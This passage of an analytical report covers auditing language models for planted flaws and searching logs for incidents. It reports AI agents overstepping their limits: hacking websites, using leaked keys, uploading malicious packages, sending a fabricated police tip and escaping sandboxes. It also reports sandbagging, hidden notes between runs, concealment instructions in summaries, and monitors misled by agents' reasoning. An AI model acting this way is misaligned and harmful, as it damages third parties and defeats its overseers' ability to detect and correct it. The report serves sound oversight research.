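| Text completion: the model continues a text outside the chat format | about 35% |
| Text completion with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's next message) with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the answer) with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
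| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion on its own made no difference, largely because the agent never tried it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The helper model made up for this by writing and running a varied set of prompts. Some other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

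An agent could also have the evidence and misread it. The Petri summaries for one model directly described how it became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery and missed the planted behaviour. A detection rate therefore depends on both the evidence a tool finds and who examines it.

### Chat, internals and training data

In AuditBench, access to the model's internals helped less than better use of chat-like access. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

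For some behaviours, access to the model's internals did help a lot. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when someone discussed a specific law. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that splits the internal activity into recognisable topics raised the figure to 8, and one that describes the activity in plain language raised it to 14. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs when it used text completion with a helper model, without access to the internals.

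Anthropic's finding that internals and training data were key in the game from Marks and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because that game involved a different flaw and a different agent. None of the AuditBench tools searched the training data, so its results don't show how much that would have helped. AuditBench is slightly encouraging for an outside auditor who has only chat access. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, but the average success rate was 22.2%.

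Combining different searches looks more promising than repeating one. With chat alone, the agent identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64. With Petri's summaries, the figures were 41 and 37. If runs succeed or fail independently, an auditor who ran the chat-only agent once would find these two behaviours 60% of the time on average. Adding a second chat-only run would raise this to 73%, while adding a run with Petri instead would raise it to 85%. Repeating a search does not help to find a behaviour that never appears in the conversations an agent tends to start.

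### False alarms

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted flaw, and the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if its tenth is right. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has no planted one. An auditor that called every model flawed would have a 100% detection rate without being able to tell flawed models from the others.

False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have a certain flaw, and that an audit detects it 90% of the time but flags 20% of the other models. It would flag 45 models correctly and 190 wrongly, so about one alarm in five would be real.

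Two experiments included benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues described a blind test of the audits Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts for the audit of these three models and two benign ones. A researcher had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

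The agent's reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but these flags were missing from the overall summary. The other two saboteurs' average scores were no worse than the benign models'. The researcher found these two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Three saboteurs and two benign models are too few to establish a rate. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

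The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and deliberately gave the three benign models odd habits that could mislead an auditor. The other team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart without training the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models.

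The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Calling every model a sandbagger would have given the same score. Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

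Critics of these experiments object that planted flaws are narrower and easier to detect than natural ones. Researchers plant a flaw by training the model intensively on one topic, whereas a natural flaw would develop during training on many tasks at once.

There is good evidence that planted flaws can be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models that had planted behaviours with that of the original models. The differences revealed what the researchers had trained the models to do, even on apparently unrelated text. The paper describes these traces as artificially strong compared with those of realistic training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that an auditor could expose planted false beliefs simply by asking a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs", because the training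 documents kept describing the false facts as surprising.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by training small models in seven ways to have the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four interpretability methods still gave very different results depending on how the researchers had planted the quirk. Mixing the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which was the most realistic way, often made it harder to read. Quirks were usually much harder still to read when a model had learned them from another flawed model's answers.

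But planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, because the process can damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that use a hidden rule to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught some of them to answer only yes or no, so they gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a less damaging method. The models that regained the most general ability also tended to be those whose rule became easier to recover with one interpretability tool, the logit lens. They found a similar pattern among 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues.

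A developer can't correct for unrealistic planting by lowering every detection rate. Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether a model with a planted flaw still has its general knowledge, chats normally and produces natural reasoning and internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues instead advise testing tools on models trained in several different ways, because nobody knows which of these models will resemble future ones with natural flaws. In their tests of the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of training to 22.2% for the hardest. The ranking of the tools also changed, so an unrealistic test can mislead a developer even about which tool is best.

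### Tests on natural flaws

Testing a method on both planted and natural flaws is more convincing than testing it on planted flaws alone. Kane, Jiao and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). They train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but let the training change only a small part of the adjustable parameters, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't.

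The method distinguished five models with planted flaws from matching models without them, which ten ways of prompting had failed to do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original, although Kane and colleagues had selected models that clearly showed their behaviour. They also tested a natural flaw in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, the false claims reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

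This suggests that the method isn't limited to artificial flaws, but there were only a few natural cases, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. An auditor also has to supply examples of the behaviour, so the method can only check for behaviours the auditor already suspects.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 was less favourable. After the successful test with the three saboteurs, Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the company's audit would probably detect a current Claude model that openly tried to sabotage Anthropic. Later that year, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Both statements can be true, because breaking rules to complete a security task is a different problem from sabotaging the developer.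 Anthropic has since added a test with a misconfigured security task that has no permitted solution.

### Using a measured detection rate

A detection rate from planted flaws applies only to that kind of flaw, planted in that way and examined with those tools. In AuditBench, the chat-only agent's detection rate was 94% for planted concern about animal welfare and 27% for planted agreement with mistaken users. An average rate therefore depends on the mix of flaws. The same agent would average about 60% on a collection with equal numbers of these two, and about 87% on one with nine times as many of the easier kind.

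Within these limits, a developer can use the detection rate to judge how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model tends to agree with mistaken users, and the audit finds nothing. If the audit detects this behaviour 90% of the time when it is present, the chance falls to about 2%, compared with about 15% if the audit detects it 27% of the time.

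No such calculation is possible for an unknown kind of flaw, because someone has to think of a flaw to plant it. Researchers can come closer by keeping the flaws secret from the people who design the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar by tuning their tools on only six of the 14 behaviours and then testing them on all 14. Success on the other eight shows that a tool can find behaviours it was not tuned for, but the same researchers had chosen all 14. Anthropic's red-teaming agent has also found behaviours that nobody planted, and the company described some of them in its system card for Claude 4. Nobody knows how many others the agent missed, so a detection rate can't be calculated from these finds.

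## Developers' searches of their own logs

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of its models' 2026 cybersecurity incidents. The company learned of them by reviewing transcripts of old test runs. Such a review can find failures that no tester anticipated, but only if someone decides to do it and the failures left traces in records the company kept.

### How a log search works

A large developer stores far more transcripts than people could read, so it has to search them in steps. It first chooses which records to include. A filter that needs little computing power, such as a program that looks for certain words or addresses, then discards most of them. A language model reads the rest and flags anything suspicious, and people check what it flags.

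Incidents can drop out at every step, so the share of all incidents that the search finds is a product:

share found = share in the frame × share that passes the filter × share that the model flags × share that people confirm

If the four shares were 80%, 95%, 80% and 90%, the search would find about 55% of the incidents. Its detection rate would be higher, about 68%, because that rate excludes incidents outside the frame.

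False alarms limit how sensitive the later steps can be. Suppose a model reviews 10 million transcripts, ten of which contain an incident. If it wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000, people will have about 10,000 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly 1,700 hours. The developer could avoid most of this work by setting a stricter threshold, but it might miss some of the ten incidents.

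### Three incidents found in a day

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company responded by checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

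The review covered 141,006 test runs. Only six of them, or one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents, and four of the six involved attacks on the same company. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A 10% sample of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, but only about a 0.3% chance of including a run from each of the three incidents.

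The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The evidence had been in the company's files for about three months before anyone looked for it, and the search found it within a day.

The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so they would not have reported them. In another incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own transcripts.

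During August, Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent internal tests. In the tests that used its own sandbox tools (software that isolates a model from other systems), it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something it should not have. But it did find that models had used faults in the sandbox settings, without compromising anything outside the sandbox. These near misses gave Anthropic a list of settings to fix.

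### Transcripts outside the frame

Anthropic intended the July review to cover every cybersecurity test in which a model could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to find these tests quickly, but the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They searched those missed transcripts and found a fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

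The July review found three of the four known incidents. The fourth was outside the records the review covered, so a better reviewer could not have found it.

METR's involvement improved the search before METR had read any transcripts, because someone had to assemble the full set for an outsider. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, whom Anthropic allows to share confidential information. This access matters because an investigator who receives only the transcripts a company has selected will miss whatever the company left out.

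METR published a report on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation, on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. This work is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### A search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of agents that work for other agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reported on 9 September that there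 were no others of similar or worse severity.

If such a search detects each incident with probability d, it finds all four with probability d⁴. This is 5% when d is about 0.47, so finding all four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47% at the 95% level. At that rate, if the searched material also contained four unknown incidents, the search would have had an 8% chance of missing them all. At a detection rate of 90%, the chance of missing both of two unknown incidents would have been 1%.

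The real uncertainty is larger because the four incidents are very similar. All occurred in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside company, Irregular, whose test environment had an open internet connection by mistake. Each affected run contained about 10 to 34 hours of work, which leaves a lot of evidence. A search that finds such cases may be much worse at finding a single unauthorised action in a short task.

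Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. All four involved internet access, and the first scan looked for it. This was a sensible way to find similar incidents, but it makes the four a weak test of the method.

The filter could miss other kinds of incident. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI has found models in training that used an internal software store to leave notes for models in other runs. Models can exchange notes this way without using a public address. A reviewer who reads one transcript at a time might also see nothing wrong, because each transcript shows only a model writing a note or reading one.

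Reading a sample of the transcripts that the filter discarded would not establish how well it works. Anthropic's first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. If people read a random 30,000 of these and found no incident, then by the rule of three up to one in 10,000 could still contain one, or about 47,000 in total. To show that the filter had missed fewer than ten, they would have to read about 140 million without finding an incident.

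Developers can test a search with less effort by adding artificial incidents to the logs and counting how many it finds. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI described a similar test of its monitors in October 2026. OpenAI used recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. Like planted flaws, simulated cases can't cover what nobody has thought of. Recorded cases are realistic, but they include only the kinds of incident that OpenAI has already found.

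### Less severe cases that surfaced later

On 9 October, a month after announcing the result of the wider search, Anthropic published more cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four types:

- A model used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- A model submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- A model got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
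- A model used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police the fabricated tip that went unnoticed for 72 days. The tip was about a homicide and included a made-up memory of seeing someone who matched the description. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the White House said that Anthropic had discovered these incidents in late September.

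In September, Anthropic reported only that it had found nothing else as severe as the four earlier incidents. The October cases are consistent with that result because Anthropic considers them significantly less severe. It says those it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

The cases raise doubts about how well the September search would work as a general inventory. Some may not have been among the 481 million transcripts, and the reviewer may have overlooked others or rated them as minor. A filter for internet access also helps little when a model is allowed to use the web, because most of its ordinary work will contain web addresses. The reviewer then has to judge whether the model was allowed to do what it did on a particular page, which is much harder than noticing that it was online.

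Anthropic left out the names of the organisations and some details, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether two reports describe the same event. The October post is therefore more useful as a list of hazard types than as a count of events.

### From event to discovery at OpenAI

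OpenAI learned of its most serious incident after the victim did. Its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI took this long even though about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, a figure that METR reported in August after also investigating the attack.

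OpenAI's models had shown earlier signs that they would go beyond their instructions to finish a task. On 15 May, an internal model looking for revenue data tried access keys that other people had accidentally left in public code, and one of them worked. OpenAI discovered this ten days later and published it in September as one of its first six incident reports. On 20 July, a day before it announced the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the model had published its benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for code, against OpenAI's instructions.

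Each of these signs could have prompted a search for similar behaviour in other logs, as the Hugging Face breach later did at Anthropic. OpenAI could not have predicted from them that its agents would attack Hugging Face.

The review that followed was still growing in late September. Within a few days, the company and outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack US government sites. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the review had been slower than the company would have liked.

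For several of the incidents at the two companies, the dates of both the event and its discovery are public:

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uses exposed access keys | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 days after the attack ended |
| OpenAI model writes unrelated instructions into its own work summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days |
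| Anthropic model sends a false tip to the police | 18 July | Late September | 72 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | August | About 7 months |

The delays in the table are probably shorter than typical, because the table can include only incidents that someone has found. An incident from September 2026 that takes as long to find as the one from January will not be found until spring 2027.

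### How long the logs last

A late search works only if the records still exist. If a company deleted its transcripts after 60 days, it would have lost the evidence of the last three incidents in the table before anyone looked for it. If it deleted them after six months, a search in August would still have been too late to find the January incident.

Network logs are a useful second source alongside transcripts because they record a connection regardless of what the model writes about it. Anthropic acknowledges that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Two teams that searched these sources separately could apply capture-recapture to their results.

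Keeping all logs for years also has disadvantages. In the runs that attacked the same company, the models gained access to several hundred rows of real data, and transcripts of such runs can contain the data the models took. A developer may then have to choose between preserving evidence and deleting personal information it should never have had.

### Reviewers that accept the agent's explanation

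When a language model reviews an agent's transcript, it reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning can help the model recognise bad intentions, but it can also mislead the model. Anthropic found a clear example when it tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The monitor, which checks transcripts after the event, consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions and a second filter.

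In the run where Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

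Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model eventually wrote that it had reached a real system, and then stopped. The monitor caught this incident, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A developer could have each transcript reviewed twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and examine any transcript flagged in either review. This would find more incidents but also produce more false alarms.

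Developers can also show the reviewer the evidence in small pieces. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time and asked whether they came from real or simulated systems. The copies rated 79% of the outputs as probably real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, although this comparison covers only the part of the run in which the model was considering the question. The models could evidently identify the evidence as real, but were less likely to do so after a long stretch of their own reasoning. A reviewer that sees only fragments may avoid that error, but it will also have less information about what the agent was trying to do.

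People can also read too much into what a model writes about its beliefs. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after more analysis, it said the models' written statements had not justified such strong claims about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

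This correction changed which hazards the known incidents revealed, but not the number of known incidents. Someone who accepted the first explanation would have closed the internet connection and might have considered the problem solved. The models would still have been ready to take harmful actions, which could have caused incidents elsewhere.

Human reviewers also dismiss some correct flags. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, such as those in which a model can score highly by cheating. In spring 2026, its staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. When the company stopped all changes for about a month in April, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for various problems. It later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now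 tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

The wider search of 481 million transcripts also used Claude as a reviewer. It found the Mythos 5 incident again, so the model's explanations did not mislead the reviewer in that case. But Anthropic says it relied heavily on language models to classify results in its analysis and could not check all of them by hand. It is more confident in comparisons, such as the rise from 1% to 50%, than in any single rate.

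For a later risk report, Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 review the company's conclusions, with access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a review can draw on evidence that never appears in transcripts, such as employees' worries. But Mythos 5 is an odd choice of reviewer, because Anthropic had found its reasoning in the PyPI incident especially biased.

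### Monitoring while the model works

Unlike a search of old logs, a live monitor can prevent harm by stopping an agent before it acts. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it developed them in response to those incidents.

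Monitors that Anthropic had built for other purposes provide a fairer test. It ran two of them on the transcripts of the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks dangerous actions in the coding tool Claude Code | 66% of actions | 7% | 55% |
| Classifiers that block hacking by users | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% | Over 40% |

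The first monitor would probably have prevented harm in two of the three incidents. Its figure for the research model may have been low because the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the monitor's instructions allowed.

The classifiers against hacking would have stopped all three runs, since a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. But they reacted to the hacking exercise itself, flagging many turns before the models had reached the internet. They would also stop most legitimate security tests, so Anthropic does not use them for such tests. The results show that the classifiers can detect hacking, but not that they can tell an incident from a normal test.

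Live monitors also check only the activity they are set up to cover. Anthropic expanded its monitoring of internal agents in the months before July, but it acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The Next Web reports that 133 million chats with contractors also ran without Anthropic's filters against biological weapons.

Anthropic now asks outside testers who work with less restricted models to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout each run. It also asks them to tell the monitor which systems the exercise includes, so that the monitor needs to rely less on the model's own account of what it is allowed to do.

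OpenAI also monitors models during training. Its *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks the number of misalignment flags from one training step to the next to notice new behaviour and relapses. OpenAI also assigned its highest priority to one type of unauthorised upload after agents that could not open each other's files put a spreadsheet on a public website to share it. Such priorities help people deal with urgent cases first, but they may also delay the review of unfamiliar behaviour if nobody has yet decided how serious it is.

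### Tens of thousands of episodes

The largest figure for incidents at AI developers comes from the news site Axios. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond that.

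The figure includes successful and unsuccessful attempts to get around safeguards, in real use and in internal tests, some of which were meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm. Under this report's definitions, some are incidents and others are near misses, while a model that breaks a rule in a fully simulated exercise has only revealed a hazard.

Such a number is compatible with either a modest problem or a serious one. Tests alone could produce it. Mills mentions that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not solve any other way. A million such runs would yield 15,000 attempts. But if only 1% of 30,000 cases came from real use, that would still be 300 cases, far more than the companies have described publicly.

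The meaning of the "tens of thousands" figure also depends on how far the investigations had progressed, because a count of open cases may include many that investigators will later dismiss or combine. Anthropic's wider search, for example, started with 9.2 million flagged transcripts and ended with four severe incidents. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke at about the same time of "dozens" of cases in which agents had accessed information without authorisation. The two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand but don't necessarily conflict, because Albanese was referring to a much narrower category.

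Developers also cannot work out the rate in real use from the cases in tests. OpenAI found, to its surprise, that models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped identify the safer model.

A count with a known denominator is easier to interpret. When a task becomes too long for a model's context window, the model writes a summary so that it can continue. OpenAI found that some of these summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or other misconduct from the user. Its monitors detected this in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% during the training of GPT-6 Astra. The detected rate fell by a factor of about eight, but the behaviour itself fell by that much only if the monitors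 were equally good at detecting it in both models.

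## Incidents found by outsiders and recorded in public databases

Outsiders can rarely search a developer's transcripts, so they depend on traces that AI agents leave elsewhere. In September 2026 several groups found many such traces on public websites. Reuters' *Agentes do caos?* (2026) counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI's technology in the two months after the company first announced that its agents had escaped containment. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after third parties reported them, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

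### Traces on public websites

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a 25-year-old German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two researchers found the activity by searching the open web, and that no monitoring system had caught it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a timed web research task and used the posts to share answers. The wiki's moderators had deleted some of the posts, but the researchers could restore most of those from the edit history.

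Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, then searched the records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses for its users and publishes reports on them. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. Most looked like attempts to retrieve data for research questions. The agents also tried to hack three of the sites that held the data, which were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The attempts were small, with seven probes against the library and 12 against Data USA, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three attempts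 had succeeded.

A week later Transluce published a second set of findings, mostly from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including one simple hacking attempt that failed. The archive also held 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of these were attacks. Transluce found no case in its data of agents obtaining non-public information.

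Other groups soon searched too, including Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company that began investigating after the first reports about government websites and published its results within days. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that Asymmetric found 55 targeted sites, including the FBI's crime statistics site and those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. Most of the data the agents collected was public. Asymmetric sells such investigations and benefits from the publicity, but other researchers can check much of the evidence because it is also public.

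### Whose agents they were

A public record can show that somebody requested a page, but usually not who. The source is clearest for the wiki, because the agents named their developer and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, as Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports. Transluce linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the same group of agents because the targets, methods and timing matched.

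At the Department of Education, more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag that began with "oai". The tag alone would be weak evidence, since anyone can add those letters to a web address. But 99.6% of the tagged requests used a combination of settings that fits one question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web research questions published by Google. The question asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment. The match makes it very likely that the requests came from an AI system working on that question. It is weaker evidence of who ran the system, because any developer can use a public benchmark.

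Other developers' models behave in similar ways. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October post in which a volunteer describes models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families trying to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs, though no attempt was shown to have succeeded. Transluce lists both the model and its operator as unknown for two other cases that volunteers described that month.

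The following table covers the cases with a known first date:

| Target | First known action | Made public | Delay | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 24 May | Early September | About 100 days | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| University of New Mexico | 25 May | 23 September | 121 days | No direct link |
| Data USA | 28 May | 23 September | 118 days | Linked to the wiki agents |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May | 30 September | 125 days | Similar methods, not confidently attributed |
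| US Department of Education | 17 June | 25 September | 100 days | Apparently OpenAI's |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20 June | 23 September | 95 days | Linked to the wiki agents |

The delays are similar mainly because outsiders started looking at about the same time. The delay can be much shorter when a victim notices the attack. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack five days after it began.

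The evidence is weaker at both ends of the period. Transluce is fairly confident about activity from 6 March 2026, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried more and more elaborate methods as the simple ones failed. Requests from November 2025 were for data from some of the same sources, but they were less sophisticated, and Transluce is less sure that the same agents made them. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes similar activity up to 16 September and possibly 20 September, a month after OpenAI had announced stricter controls. Either these were OpenAI's agents and the controls had not stopped them, or at least one other operator had the same problem and hadn't noticed it or hadn't said so.

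### Gaps in the public traces

The researchers could find only activity that had passed through a site with public records. An agent that opened a page directly would have left traces in its developer's logs and the website's logs, but not on urlquery.net. Public records may also be incomplete. The German wiki stores only edits of more than 64 characters, and another site that the agents used stores only those of more than 100, so a short message could be lost. A few deleted pages cannot be recovered. Asymmetric also reported evidence that the agents had used unusual tactics to erase records.

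The traces also lack the agents' reasoning. collusion.wiki reports that its researchers could not tell whether the agents were in training or in a test, and that the internal reasoning would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives. Transluce had the same difficulty with the requests that came just before the hacking attempt on the Department of Education. OpenAI has the reasoning, so its review could establish the purpose of actions that outsiders can only describe.

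Successful attacks may be particularly hard for outsiders to see. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Officials said the portal held no individual medical records. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September, and the prime minister announced the breach on 23 September. Transluce's report, published the same day, covered attempts on a different Australian agency two days after the breach, none of which appeared to have succeeded. Cable and colleagues warn that they can't rule out successful attacks by other means or through private scans, which urlquery.net doesn't publish, and the Medicare breach is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

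### Estimating the total from the overlap

Some of the activity that Transluce found was already known to OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that Transluce gave the company new details about cases that someone had previously identified, and that it also found activity that was not clearly OpenAI's. Capture-recapture could use such an overlap to estimate how many cases neither side has found. It would need three counts, all in the same unit and for the same period:

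- the cases that OpenAI had found before it saw the outsiders' results
- the cases that outsiders had found and that really involved OpenAI's agents
- the cases on both lists

The published figures are not enough. Asymmetric's 55 websites could serve as the second count if the attribution is right. For the first, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026) reports only that OpenAI had informed "dozens" of organisations and that its review would take several more months. Neither figure gives the overlap, which matters most. Suppose that OpenAI had found 60 affected websites and outsiders 55:

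| Websites on both lists | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 73 | 3 |
| 30 | 110 | 25 |
| 15 | 220 | 120 |

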